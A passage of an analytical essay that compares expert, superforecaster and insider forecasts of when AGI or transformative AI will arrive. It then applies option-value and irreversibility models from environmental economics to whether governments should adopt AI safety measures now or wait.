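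*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute questioned its panel of experts, which includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, and a separate group of superforecasters. It defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Respondents estimated the chance that most of the expert panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and when this would happen if it did. Both groups gave a median chance of 80%. The median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

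These dates assume that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI has arrived. On the same assumption, experts gave a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying by 80% to remove that assumption gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. Experts were also forecasting when the panel will agree, which may be later than when they expect AGI. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 may answer 2040 because they think the panel will argue about it until then. Comments on *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute had to correct its account of earlier results on this point.

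A looser definition gives much earlier dates. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026 about AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought it already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five years. The sample is too small to carry much weight, but the result shows how much the date can depend on the definition.

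| Who answered, and when | What they forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than humans | 2042 |
| AI Impacts' researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than humans | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
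| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| Cybernews' researchers, October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | 2029–2031 |

### Why "tasks" and "occupations" give different dates

A machine that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, so the second date in the table should be no later than the first. Instead, it is 56 years later, and the gap was even larger in earlier rounds of the survey.

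| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts asked different people the two questions, so individual researchers didn't necessarily contradict themselves. But it assigned the questions at random, so a difference in opinion between the two groups can't explain a gap this large.

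*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 round, describes other differences between the questions. People who forecast the automation of all occupations first considered several particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon's working day may bring to mind obstacles that thinking about "every task" does not. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

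The format of the question also affects the dates people give. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some people gave the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while others gave the chance for fixed numbers of years ahead. The second format tends to produce later dates. AI Impacts then fits a curve to each person's answers and combines the curves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. For example, if three researchers put the chance by 2040 at 90%, 20% and 10%, their average is 40%, but the middle answer is 20%.

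An official who is planning for the next five years needs the early part of these distributions more than the median. In 2023, the combined forecast reached 10% by 2027 for tasks, but not until 2037 for occupations. If the chance for tasks rises steadily from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, the median year, it will be 18% by 2031, while the chance for occupations will still be below 10%. The same community of researchers gave both forecasts, in response to different wordings of the question.

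### Prominent people on both sides

The AI Futures Project gives some of the earliest dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), its November forecast, gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Dario Amodei said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later, he described AI with the abilities of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" as almost certain by 2030, in a statement that Ord quotes in his essay for Forethought.

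Many of the warnings that made headlines in September 2026 were about AI's dangers and did not predict when AGI would arrive. Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to develop gradually, said he now saw a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not unreasonable" as an estimate, as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports.

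Hinton's 10% still implies at least a 10% chance that AI capable of killing everyone will exist within the decade. If such AI would have an even chance of killing everyone, the implied chance of its arrival rises to about 20%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a much higher figure from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly gave a 70% chance of extinction within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

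Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, believes that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also expects that researchers will need different methods. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He meant to counter what he saw as overexcitement in the industry, yet a date around 2035 is earlier than the medians in both large surveys, although he was not forecasting exactly what the surveys asked about.

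The meanings of "short" and "long" have also changed. Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner, who observed that a short timeline once meant 10 to 20 years, and that many defenders of long timelines now give those figures. Researchers who agree on how AI might advance can also disagree about when it will. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), most participants treated an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence of automating AI research, but they differed widely on when it would come and how fast it would be.

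### The 2022 tournament, checked three years later

One way to choose between these groups is to compare how well they have forecast AI so far. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered 172 questions. The AI experts and superforecasters failed to persuade each other about extinction, but *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

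Both groups had underestimated AI, and superforecasters had done so by more. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
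| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that superforecasters gave it. How much this should raise an outsider's trust in the experts depends on how independent the questions are. All four mostly measure the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected. If we count them as one observation, the results favour the experts by about 3 to 1. The odds would be about 65 to 1 if the questions were independent, because we could then multiply the four ratios together.

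Even that may be generous, because the experts were also more optimistic about technology in other fields. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, but the experts did so by more. Specialists may tend to expect rapid progress in their own subject, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

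Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate, but still not clearly better than the formula. Forecasters' short-run accuracy also had almost no correlation with how worried they were about AI in 2100, so we can't use the tournament to decide whose view of the distant future to adopt.

Superforecasters no longer appear to expect slower AI progress than experts do. In the institute's 2026 survey, their median date for AGI was slightly earlier than the experts'. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030. Both groups may still be underestimating the pace of progress. In late April, METR's estimate of the task length AI could handle with 80% reliability (the 80% horizon) was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected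 it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours. If the 80% horizon then doubled every 196 days, the slower of METR's two rates for its 50% horizon, it would pass eight hours in early 2027.

### Grading AI 2027 and the company leaders

Kokotajlo and his colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, in enough detail to be checked later. The AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the estimate had risen to 70–90% by autumn 2026. An event the scenario placed two years after publication would take about three years at 65% of the predicted pace, and two and a half years at 80%.

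Some of its predictions were too cautious. In the scenario, the largest AI company had annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, while Anthropic's actual figure was about $65 billion. The scenario's record so far is good for a forecast that many readers found extreme. But its boldest claims are about 2027, when it predicts that AI will take over AI research and progress will accelerate sharply. Its accuracy up to autumn 2026 shows that the authors judged the ordinary trend well, but is only weak evidence that the acceleration will happen.

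Todd, who wrote an influential case in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, also compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI researchers had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Most of what the leaders predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months. As a rough guide, if Amodei's January 2025 forecast were too short by the same factor of up to three, its latest date would move from the end of 2027 to as late as about the start of 2034.

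The largest misses were in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet validated the proof. In 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted such progress, and Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Todd himself had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 at only 7%.

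Todd's comparison mostly covers benchmarks and revenue. The cautious forecasters were right about the economy, because AI had not yet had a large effect on GDP or employment. A person can therefore trust the company leaders' forecasts of what models will be able to do and still doubt their forecasts of how quickly these abilities will transform the world.

### Reasons to discount the short timelines

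Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the field attracts people who expect a lot from AI, which would bias forecasts of AI timelines as well as estimates of extinction risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also warns that surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. The bias is probably stronger among people who make headlines. For example, the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. Palisade acknowledges that it found them through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to accept, and that safety teams are over-represented (SMARTmania, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*).

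Money is another reason for caution. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, one of those interviewed, invited viewers to be suspicious because the company pays her. Predicting that powerful AI will arrive soon can attract investors. A warning that it may kill everyone could also suggest a powerful product, but it is less obviously good for business because it encourages governments to restrict the company. It therefore makes sense to discount executives' dates more than their warnings. Some sceptics also have financial interests. LeCun, for example, left Meta to start a company developing an alternative to large language models.

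Researchers with short timelines also rely on much of the same evidence. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report on Anthropic as the biggest single reason for their November forecast. METR estimated a speed-up of 2 times but would not have been surprised if the true figure had been anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If ten researchers shorten their timelines after reading that report, an outsider should count the ten changes as much closer to one new piece of evidence than to ten. The same is true of researchers who rely on similar assumptions, such as that AI which writes good code will soon be able to choose good research projects.

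### Reasons to take insiders seriously

Insiders know things that others don't, because companies use new models for months before releasing them and only they can see how much of their research AI is doing. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's (2026) *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* moved their timelines only slightly. Less than three months later, METR's work with Anthropic implied that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Even under Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. If the estimate is right, some of the best-informed outsiders were too cautious because they lacked the company's data, even though their timelines were already short.

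A warning is also more credible when the speaker gives something up to make it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of research there and at OpenAI. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private. His resignation is good evidence that he means it, though sincere people can still be wrong about dates. It is weaker evidence about the executives, because nobody else can check their private remarks.

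Christiano's warning is also informative because he had expected gradual progress, so he was not repeating a view he had always held. An outsider learns more when someone changes a known position than when a lifelong pessimist says AI is dangerous or a regular critic such as Marcus finds fault with another language model. But we are more likely to hear about changes that make news than about a researcher who quietly moves a forecast from 2032 to 2040.

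### Averaging two views

An outsider who can't tell which group is right can give each view a weight and average them. Ord suggests that people could do a lot worse than to mix the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil in this way. Suppose one group of experts gives transformative AI a 40% chance within five years, and a larger group gives it 5%. If an official gives the first group's view a weight of one-third, her own probability is

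1/3 × 40% + 2/3 × 5% ≈ 17%.

Most of the 17% comes from the view she thinks is probably wrong. Even if she gives that view a weight of only one-tenth, her estimate is 8.5%. To get below 10%, she has to be more than six-sevenths sure that the other group is right. It is therefore a mistake to adopt the 5% just because the majority holds it, or the 40% because the people who hold it are famous.

Many of the people who hold these views rely on the same evidence, so the weights should not simply reflect how many hold each one. One approach is to start with a rough guess and adjust it for each group's record. Suppose the official first gives the short view a weight of one-fifth, or odds of 1 to 4. The tournament results favoured the faster forecasters by about 3 to 1, but she reduces this to 2 to 1 because of the experts' errors on climate technology. Her odds become 2 to 4, which is a weight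 of one-third. Someone else could reasonably choose different figures, but they would have to explain which evidence they weighed differently.

The two views also have to be about the same event. If the 40% is for AI that can do a company's research and the 5% is for AI that can do every human occupation, both groups may be right, and the average is meaningless. Some forecasters prefer a geometric average of the odds, which gives about 11% in this example. That method suits a case where both groups are making imperfect estimates of the same quantity. A plain average is better if one group basically understands AI and the other doesn't, and she can't tell which.

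If five years pass without transformative AI, she should trust the short view less but not dismiss it. The group that held it had given that outcome a 60% chance and the other group had given it 95%, so her weight on the short view would fall from 33% to 24%.

How much she needs to defer depends on what she is deciding. Suppose the emergency plan and the licensing system from the earlier invented example have to justify their costs within these five years. The plan is worth having even on the majority's view. Licensing becomes the better choice at a probability of about 24%, which she would reach only by giving the short-timelines view more than half the weight.

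## Whether uncertainty favours waiting or acting

An official who can't tell whether a licensing system is worth its cost could also decide later. In a few years she may know whether the short timelines were right. But if transformative AI arrives in the meantime, she will have missed her chance to prepare. Economists have studied choices like this since the 1970s, mostly in cases involving factories, wild land and pollution.

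### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Option value is what a person gains by keeping a choice open until they know more. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business decisions in their book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) sets out a simple version of their model. A firm is deciding whether to build a factory that will make one widget a year forever. It can't recover the money it spends on the factory. The price of widgets will either rise or fall next year and then stay the same.

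Suppose the factory costs $800, a widget sells for $100 today, and next year's price will be $150 or $50 with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected income from a factory built now is worth $1,100, so the firm makes an expected profit of $300. If the firm waits a year, it will build only if the price has risen, and its profit will then be $850. That profit has a 50% chance and would come a year later, so waiting is worth about $386 today. Waiting is therefore worth $86 more than building now, and this difference is the option value.

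When a government sets up a licensing system, it trains inspectors, companies spend years adapting to the rules, and some researchers abandon projects that the rules make too expensive. If the danger from AI turns out to be slight, nobody gets that money and time back. Measures like this are harder to justify than a simple comparison of costs and benefits suggests, because the comparison ignores the value of waiting.

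However, the firm gains from waiting only because it will learn the price. Fisher points out that the option to postpone is worthless to someone who learns nothing in the meantime. The OECD likewise treats the opportunity to learn as a third condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. People who cite deep uncertainty as a reason to wait often leave this condition out. Someone who knows nothing about AI timelines and expects to learn nothing about them in the next five years gains no option value by waiting.

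### Damage that nobody can undo

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used the same reasoning to argue for protecting nature in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). In their model, a government can develop a tract of wild land now or leave it alone and still have the option to develop it later, but it can't turn developed land back into wilderness.

Suppose development brings a benefit of 1 this decade and 10 in the next. The wild land brings nothing this decade and either 4 or 14 in the next, with equal probability. By then the government will know which.

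- If the government develops now, it gets 1 + 10 = 11.
- If it leaves the land alone and plans with averages, it expects the wilderness to be worth 9. It would therefore develop in the next decade and get 10, so developing now looks better.
- If it leaves the land alone and decides once it knows the value, it gets 10 half the time and 14 half the time. The average is 12, so leaving the land alone is better.

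The difference between 12 and 10 is what Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. If A and B are the uncertain values of the two uses, quasi-option value equals E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]), where E means the average. It is never negative, because a person who chooses after seeing the values does at least as well on average as one who chooses before.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar conclusion using the example of a planned Paris ring road that threatened public forests. Planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

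Fisher later proved that his model with Arrow is equivalent to Dixit and Pindyck's. In both, the person deciding should give extra weight to whichever choice leaves the other one available. The models seem to give opposite advice about AI because people disagree about which step is irreversible. People who fear needless regulation think it is setting up the licensing system, while people who fear losing control of AI think it is letting a company build a system that nobody can shut down.

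One decision can involve both kinds of irreversibility. A power company can't recover the cost of its filters if the pollution turns out to be harmless, and a lake may never recover if the company doesn't fit them. Sims writes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that sunk costs and inflexible politics often affect the decision more than permanent environmental damage does, which would favour waiting. But Sims thought this finding should be re-examined where pollution might pass a tipping point, and people who call for urgent mitigation believe AI has one.

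The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that irreversibility is also a matter of degree. Some effects fade by themselves, and people can reverse others if they try. A licensing law that expires after five years commits a country to less than a permanent one does, although companies still lose what they spent on compliance.

### A model of starting now or waiting five years

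A small model can combine the two irreversibilities. It is an illustration with invented figures. A government is considering a measure that takes five years to prepare, and it can start now or wait five years and then decide. The result depends on four quantities:

- p is the chance that transformative AI arrives between five and ten years from now.
- D is the loss that the measure prevents if it is ready in time.
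- C is the cost of the measure.
- q is the chance that five years of waiting show the measure to be needless, so that the government never pays for it.

| When AI arrives | If the government starts now | If it waits five years |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | Too late | Too late |
| In 5 to 10 years | In time | Too late |
| After 10 years | In time | In time |

Starting now makes a difference to the loss only if AI arrives in five to ten years, so its expected benefit is pD. Waiting saves an expected qC. The government should therefore start now if

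pD > qC.

Suppose C = 1 and q = 0.5. If the measure prevents a loss of 20, starting now is better when p is above 0.5/20, or 2.5%. If it prevents a loss of only 3, p has to be above 0.5/3, or about 17%.

Someone who doesn't know when AI will arrive could take p from one of the old rules for representing ignorance.

| Rule | p | If D = 20 | If D = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread over the next 100 years | 5% | Start now | Wait |
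| Laplace's rule, counting from 1956 | 6% | Start now | Wait |
| Even spread over the logarithm of the wait, 1 to 100 years | 15% | Start now | Wait |

The three values of p differ by a factor of three but lead to the same decision, which here depends on how much the measure would save compared with its cost. An official might therefore learn more from studying what the measure would achieve than from another argument about timelines. For some other measures, the choice of p does change the decision. If D = 5, the break-even value of p is 10%, and the government should start now only if it uses the logarithmic spread.

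The model leaves out some advantages of waiting. If AI arrives within five years, neither plan is ready, but a government that waited has kept its money. It can also earn interest on money it spends later, and future losses count for less. With a discount rate of 4% a year, the break-even values rise from 2.5% to about 4% and from 17% to about 26%. Neither change alters the decisions in the table.

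The value of q matters more. If Ord is right in his Forethought essay that the uncertainty will last until the events are upon us, q might be 0.1 instead of 0.5. The break-even values then fall to 0.5% and about 3%, and the government should start now in every case in the table. This is a problem for anyone who argues for waiting because nobody can foresee the course of AI, since their argument requires people to know a lot more in five years than they do today.

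### When doubt about the date makes preparation more urgent

In the model, uncertainty about the date can be a reason to hurry, as advocates of urgency often argue, or a reason to relax, as their opponents argue. The effect depends on the best guess a person starts with.

Suppose Dora is certain that AI will arrive in exactly 30 years. Her p is zero, so she should wait. If she becomes less sure and thinks it could arrive at any time in the next 60 years, her p rises to 8%, and she should start now on a measure that prevents a loss of 20. Emil is certain that AI will arrive in exactly seven years. His p is 100%, so he should start now on both measures, but his p falls as he becomes less sure.

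| Best guess | How uncertain | p |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | Certain | 0% |
| 30 years | Any time from 15 to 45 years | 0% |
| 30 years | Any time from now to 60 years | 8% |
| 7 years | Certain | 100% |
| 7 years | Any time from 2 to 12 years | 50% |
| 7 years | Even over the logarithm, from about half a year to 100 years | 13% |

In the last row, Emil should still start the measure that prevents a loss of 20 but wait on the one that prevents a loss of 3. Doubt therefore makes Dora's and Emil's decisions more alike. People who expect AI in the distant future should prepare more because they might be wrong, and people who expect it in about seven years should be a little more selective.

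Someone certain that AI will arrive in three years is more like Dora than Emil. Her p is zero because no five-year measure could be ready in time, and doubt would give her a reason to start one. But more doubt doesn't always raise a low p. If Dora spreads her probability evenly over 1,000 years, her p falls back to 0.5%, and she should wait.

### Paying for the first step only

So far, the example has assumed that the government must either start the whole measure or do nothing. Supporters of gradual mitigation would rather spend a little now and decide on the rest later. Suppose the government can spend 0.2 now on drafting a law and training a small staff. After the five years, it can complete the measure in one more year for the remaining 0.8 if the measure still seems necessary. This plan comes too late only if AI arrives within six years.

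The table gives the expected cost of each plan, including losses from AI that arrives in five to ten years.

| Loss prevented | Rule for p | Start everything now | Wait | Pay for the first step now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Even spread | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 20 | Laplace's rule | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 20 | Logarithmic spread | 1.0 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| 3 | Even spread | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Laplace's rule | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
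| 3 | Logarithmic spread | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.72 |

Paying for the first step is the cheapest plan in five of the six cases, including both measures under the even spread and Laplace's rule. A government that trusted either rule could therefore choose it without settling how large the loss would be. Postponing the expensive part provides most of the option value, and shortening the time needed to finish provides most of the protection.

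But the plan works only if the government can finish quickly. If the second step takes three years instead of one, the cost in the first row rises from 0.8 to 1.2, and starting everything now is cheaper.

### Measures that do harm

The model also leaves out any harm from a needless measure beyond wasted money. The best argument for going slowly on restrictions is that they can make things worse. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe several ways that policies confining powerful AI to a few companies could do this.

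- Only those companies' employees would have the deep access to the best models that safety research needs.
- Society would rely on the restriction, and would have weaker defences elsewhere if a thief stole a model or a method of alignment failed.
- Companies might leave safety decisions to the AI system because they didn't trust its users. They might also give it access to private information, such as a person's search history, so that it could judge what the person intended. The system would then have more of the independence and access that people fear in a superintelligence.

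Less ambitious rules can also have bad effects. If a law classifies the whole insurance industry as high-risk, it covers software that reads scanned forms as well as software that rejects claims. And if a law treats every decision as either fully automated or not, companies have less reason to develop forms of supervision that fall in between.

Let h be the chance that the measure does harm of this kind, and H the size of the loss. If waiting would reveal the problem in time to avoid it, the government should start now only if

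pD > qC + hH.

Suppose D and H are both 20, so the measure could do as much harm as it was meant to prevent.

| Chance that the measure does harm | Break-even p | Rules for p under which the government should start now |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | All three |
| 5% | 7.5% | Logarithmic spread only |
| 15% | 17.5% | None |

A 5% chance of serious harm triples the break-even value of p. The choice of timeline, which didn't matter when D was 20, then determines whether waiting or acting is better.

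The objection is weaker if waiting wouldn't reveal the harm, because a government that waited would still adopt the measure half the time and do the same harm later. With a 5% chance of harm, the break-even p would then be 5% instead of 7.5%. Waiting helps most when a small trial or another country's experience can reveal the harm.

H may also be much smaller than D. If a licensing law leaves only three companies in the market, a later legislature can repeal it and competitors may return, although they will have lost years. Defenders of the law can argue that losing control of AI would be permanent, but Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the restriction itself makes such a loss more likely. There is no more of a record to consult on this question than on dates, so h is about as hard to estimate as p.

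The chance of harm differs greatly between measures. It is close to zero for an emergency plan or a duty to report accidents, so the simpler version of the model is good enough for them. For bans, licences and export controls, officials have to estimate the chance of harm, which can depend on when AI arrives. According to Ord, the White House considered that export controls on chips might help China build its own industry, but was thinking mainly about shorter timelines.

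### Does expecting to learn more justify caution now?

Under the version of the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) examines when standard economic theory supports a rule like this. It compares two societies that face the same risk, one that expects scientists to learn more about the risk and one that does not, and considers whether the first should be more careful today.

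In their model, people consume something that may later prove toxic, and the damage is proportional to the amount that has accumulated. The prospect of better information affects how much they should consume now in two opposite ways. They will be able to stop later if the substance is toxic and consume freely if it is safe, so they can expect to be better off, which is a reason to consume more now. But their future consumption will also vary more, because it will depend more on what they learn. People who are "prudent", in the economists' sense that they save more when their future income becomes riskier, will respond by consuming less now.

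Which effect is stronger depends on people's attitudes to risk. Let v be the utility function, which gives the satisfaction a person gets from each level of consumption. Risk aversion is A = −v″/v′ and prudence is P = −v‴/v″. Gollier and colleagues found that better information justifies more caution now only if

P ≥ 2A.

For a common type of utility function, A = γ/x and P = (γ + 1)/x, where x is consumption and γ measures how strongly the person dislikes risk. The condition then becomes γ ≤ 1. Published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so it is unclear whether real people meet it.

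In a simulation with γ = 0.5, better information reduced the best level of consumption in the first period from 10 to 4. When people also couldn't remove the toxic stock later, the best level fell below 2. With γ = 2 and no such constraint, better information raised it. With γ = 1, better information made no difference. This may be why several economic models of the climate found that the prospect of learning hardly affected the best policy, since many of them used a utility function with γ = 1.

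Gollier and colleagues asked only whether expecting to learn is a reason to be more cautious than one would otherwise be. They don't conclude that caution is wrong when γ is above 1. People on both sides of the AI debate say that researchers will soon know more, and use this to argue either for holding back or for going ahead in the meantime. On this analysis, the prospect of learning doesn't by itself justify either conclusion. The model fits harms that build up with use, such as a growing dependence on unreliable software, better than it fits a single system escaping human control.

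### What carries over from climate economics

In a similar debate among climate researchers, Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues argued in *Scientific uncertainty and climate change* (2014) that greater uncertainty about warming strengthens the case for cutting emissions. Their main reason is that damage rises faster than temperature. Suppose damage equals the square of the warming in degrees, so that three degrees does damage of 9. If the warming is equally likely to be 1.5 or 4.5 degrees, the average is still three degrees, but the average damage is (2.25 + 20.25)/2, or about 11. They also found in simulations that greater uncertainty makes a given effort to cut emissions more likely to miss its temperature target.

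This reasoning applies to how much harm AI might do, if a disaster twice as large is more than twice as bad. It applies less neatly to when AI will arrive. In the model, a measure that takes five years to prepare is too late whether AI arrives in one year or in four, so the earlier arrival is no worse for it. This is why uncertainty makes preparation more urgent for Dora but less urgent for Emil.

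Martin Weitzman made a more radical argument in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Scientists have too little data to rule out extreme warming, so its probability may fall only slowly as the temperature considered increases. If people's losses grow without limit as their consumption approaches zero, the expected loss can be infinite, and society should apparently pay almost anything to avoid it. The best policy then depends on the extreme outcomes, even if they are very unlikely. Other economists, including William Nordhaus, objected that this result depends on special assumptions about the probabilities and the losses.

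Even a milder form of Weitzman's argument is a reason not to base D on the most likely outcome. An official who considers only what AI will probably do may conclude that a measure saves 3, although a small chance of catastrophe raises the average to 20. But a measure could also do extreme harm. A treaty that gave one organisation control of all advanced AI might lead to a permanent dictatorship, and a ban might prevent people from developing a cure for the next pandemic. If both D and H include unlikely catastrophes, the official needs to consider both to reach a decision.

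The remedy is also less well understood for AI than for climate change. Climate scientists disagree about how much a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet, but they agree that emitting less means less warming. AI experts disagree about whether licensing would raise or lower the risk.

In some respects, the comparison with climate change understates the urgency of preparing for AI. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) lists long time horizons among the complications of environmental policy. At a discount rate of 4% a year, a loss that occurs in 100 years counts for only 2% of its full size, which is why economists argue so much about discount rates for the climate. A loss that occurs in seven years counts for 76%, so the choice of discount rate matters much less for someone who thinks AI may arrive that soon.

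### Acemoglu and Lensman on adopting AI slowly

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply the theory of irreversible decisions to AI. They model an economy in which each sector, such as education or banking, can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become by then.

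Nobody knows in advance whether there will be a disaster, but each year without one makes people more confident that none is coming. In the main example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

In this example, a sector should switch when

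N − O > μλη × [O/(r − g₀) + (δ − 1)N/(r − g)].

The left side is the sector's yearly gain from using the new technology, which produces N, instead of the old one, which produces O. On the right, μ is the current chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector would then be unable to switch back. The bracket is the total loss if that happened. It depends on the damage δ (expressed as a multiple of the sector's output), the discount rate r, and the growth rates of the old and new technologies, g₀ and g.

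Acemoglu and Lensman set r at 4% and g₀ at 2%. They assumed that half of the sectors using the new technology could not switch back, and that damage would range from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, the best adoption path takes about 40 years to reach every sector. Their formula implies that only about 3% of sectors should have switched after 20 years.

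Their most surprising result is that a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly when the possible damage is large. This is because permanent damage grows along with the technology, while the benefits lost to a short delay are small compared with the enormous benefits still to come. At a growth rate of 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years. If the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth should speed up adoption instead.

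The number of years depends heavily on the figures chosen. The formula divides the yearly damage by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. This gap is 1.4 percentage points in the first case and 0.2 in the second, so the same yearly damage counts seven times as much in the second. The general result, that adoption should start slowly and then accelerate, doesn't depend on such a narrow gap.

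Acemoglu and Lensman also assumed that people learn about the danger at the same speed no matter how few sectors use the technology, so delaying adoption doesn't slow learning in their model. If people learn mostly by using AI, trying it early in a few sectors may be better. If regulation can prevent the harmful uses, faster adoption can be best.

Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too quickly, because they would bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman recommend taxes that differ between sectors. If that is impractical, the government could ban the technology from the most dangerous sectors until it seems reasonably safe, and let companies in other sectors choose whether to adopt it.

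This paper's main conclusion is that adoption should be gradual, but the policy it recommends is close to the opposite of gradual mitigation. The government would restrict most sectors at the start, before anyone had observed harm, and relax the restrictions as years passed without a disaster. Under gradual mitigation, it would start with mild measures and tighten them as evidence of harm came in. By Narayanan and Kapoor's criteria, keeping AI out of whole sectors because of expected harm would be an extraordinary measure.

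The paper is also about how widely people use an existing technology, which improves at the same speed however slowly they adopt it. Keeping AI out of schools and banks would do nothing to stop a system that escaped from its developer.

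## Whether warnings would come in time for gradual measures

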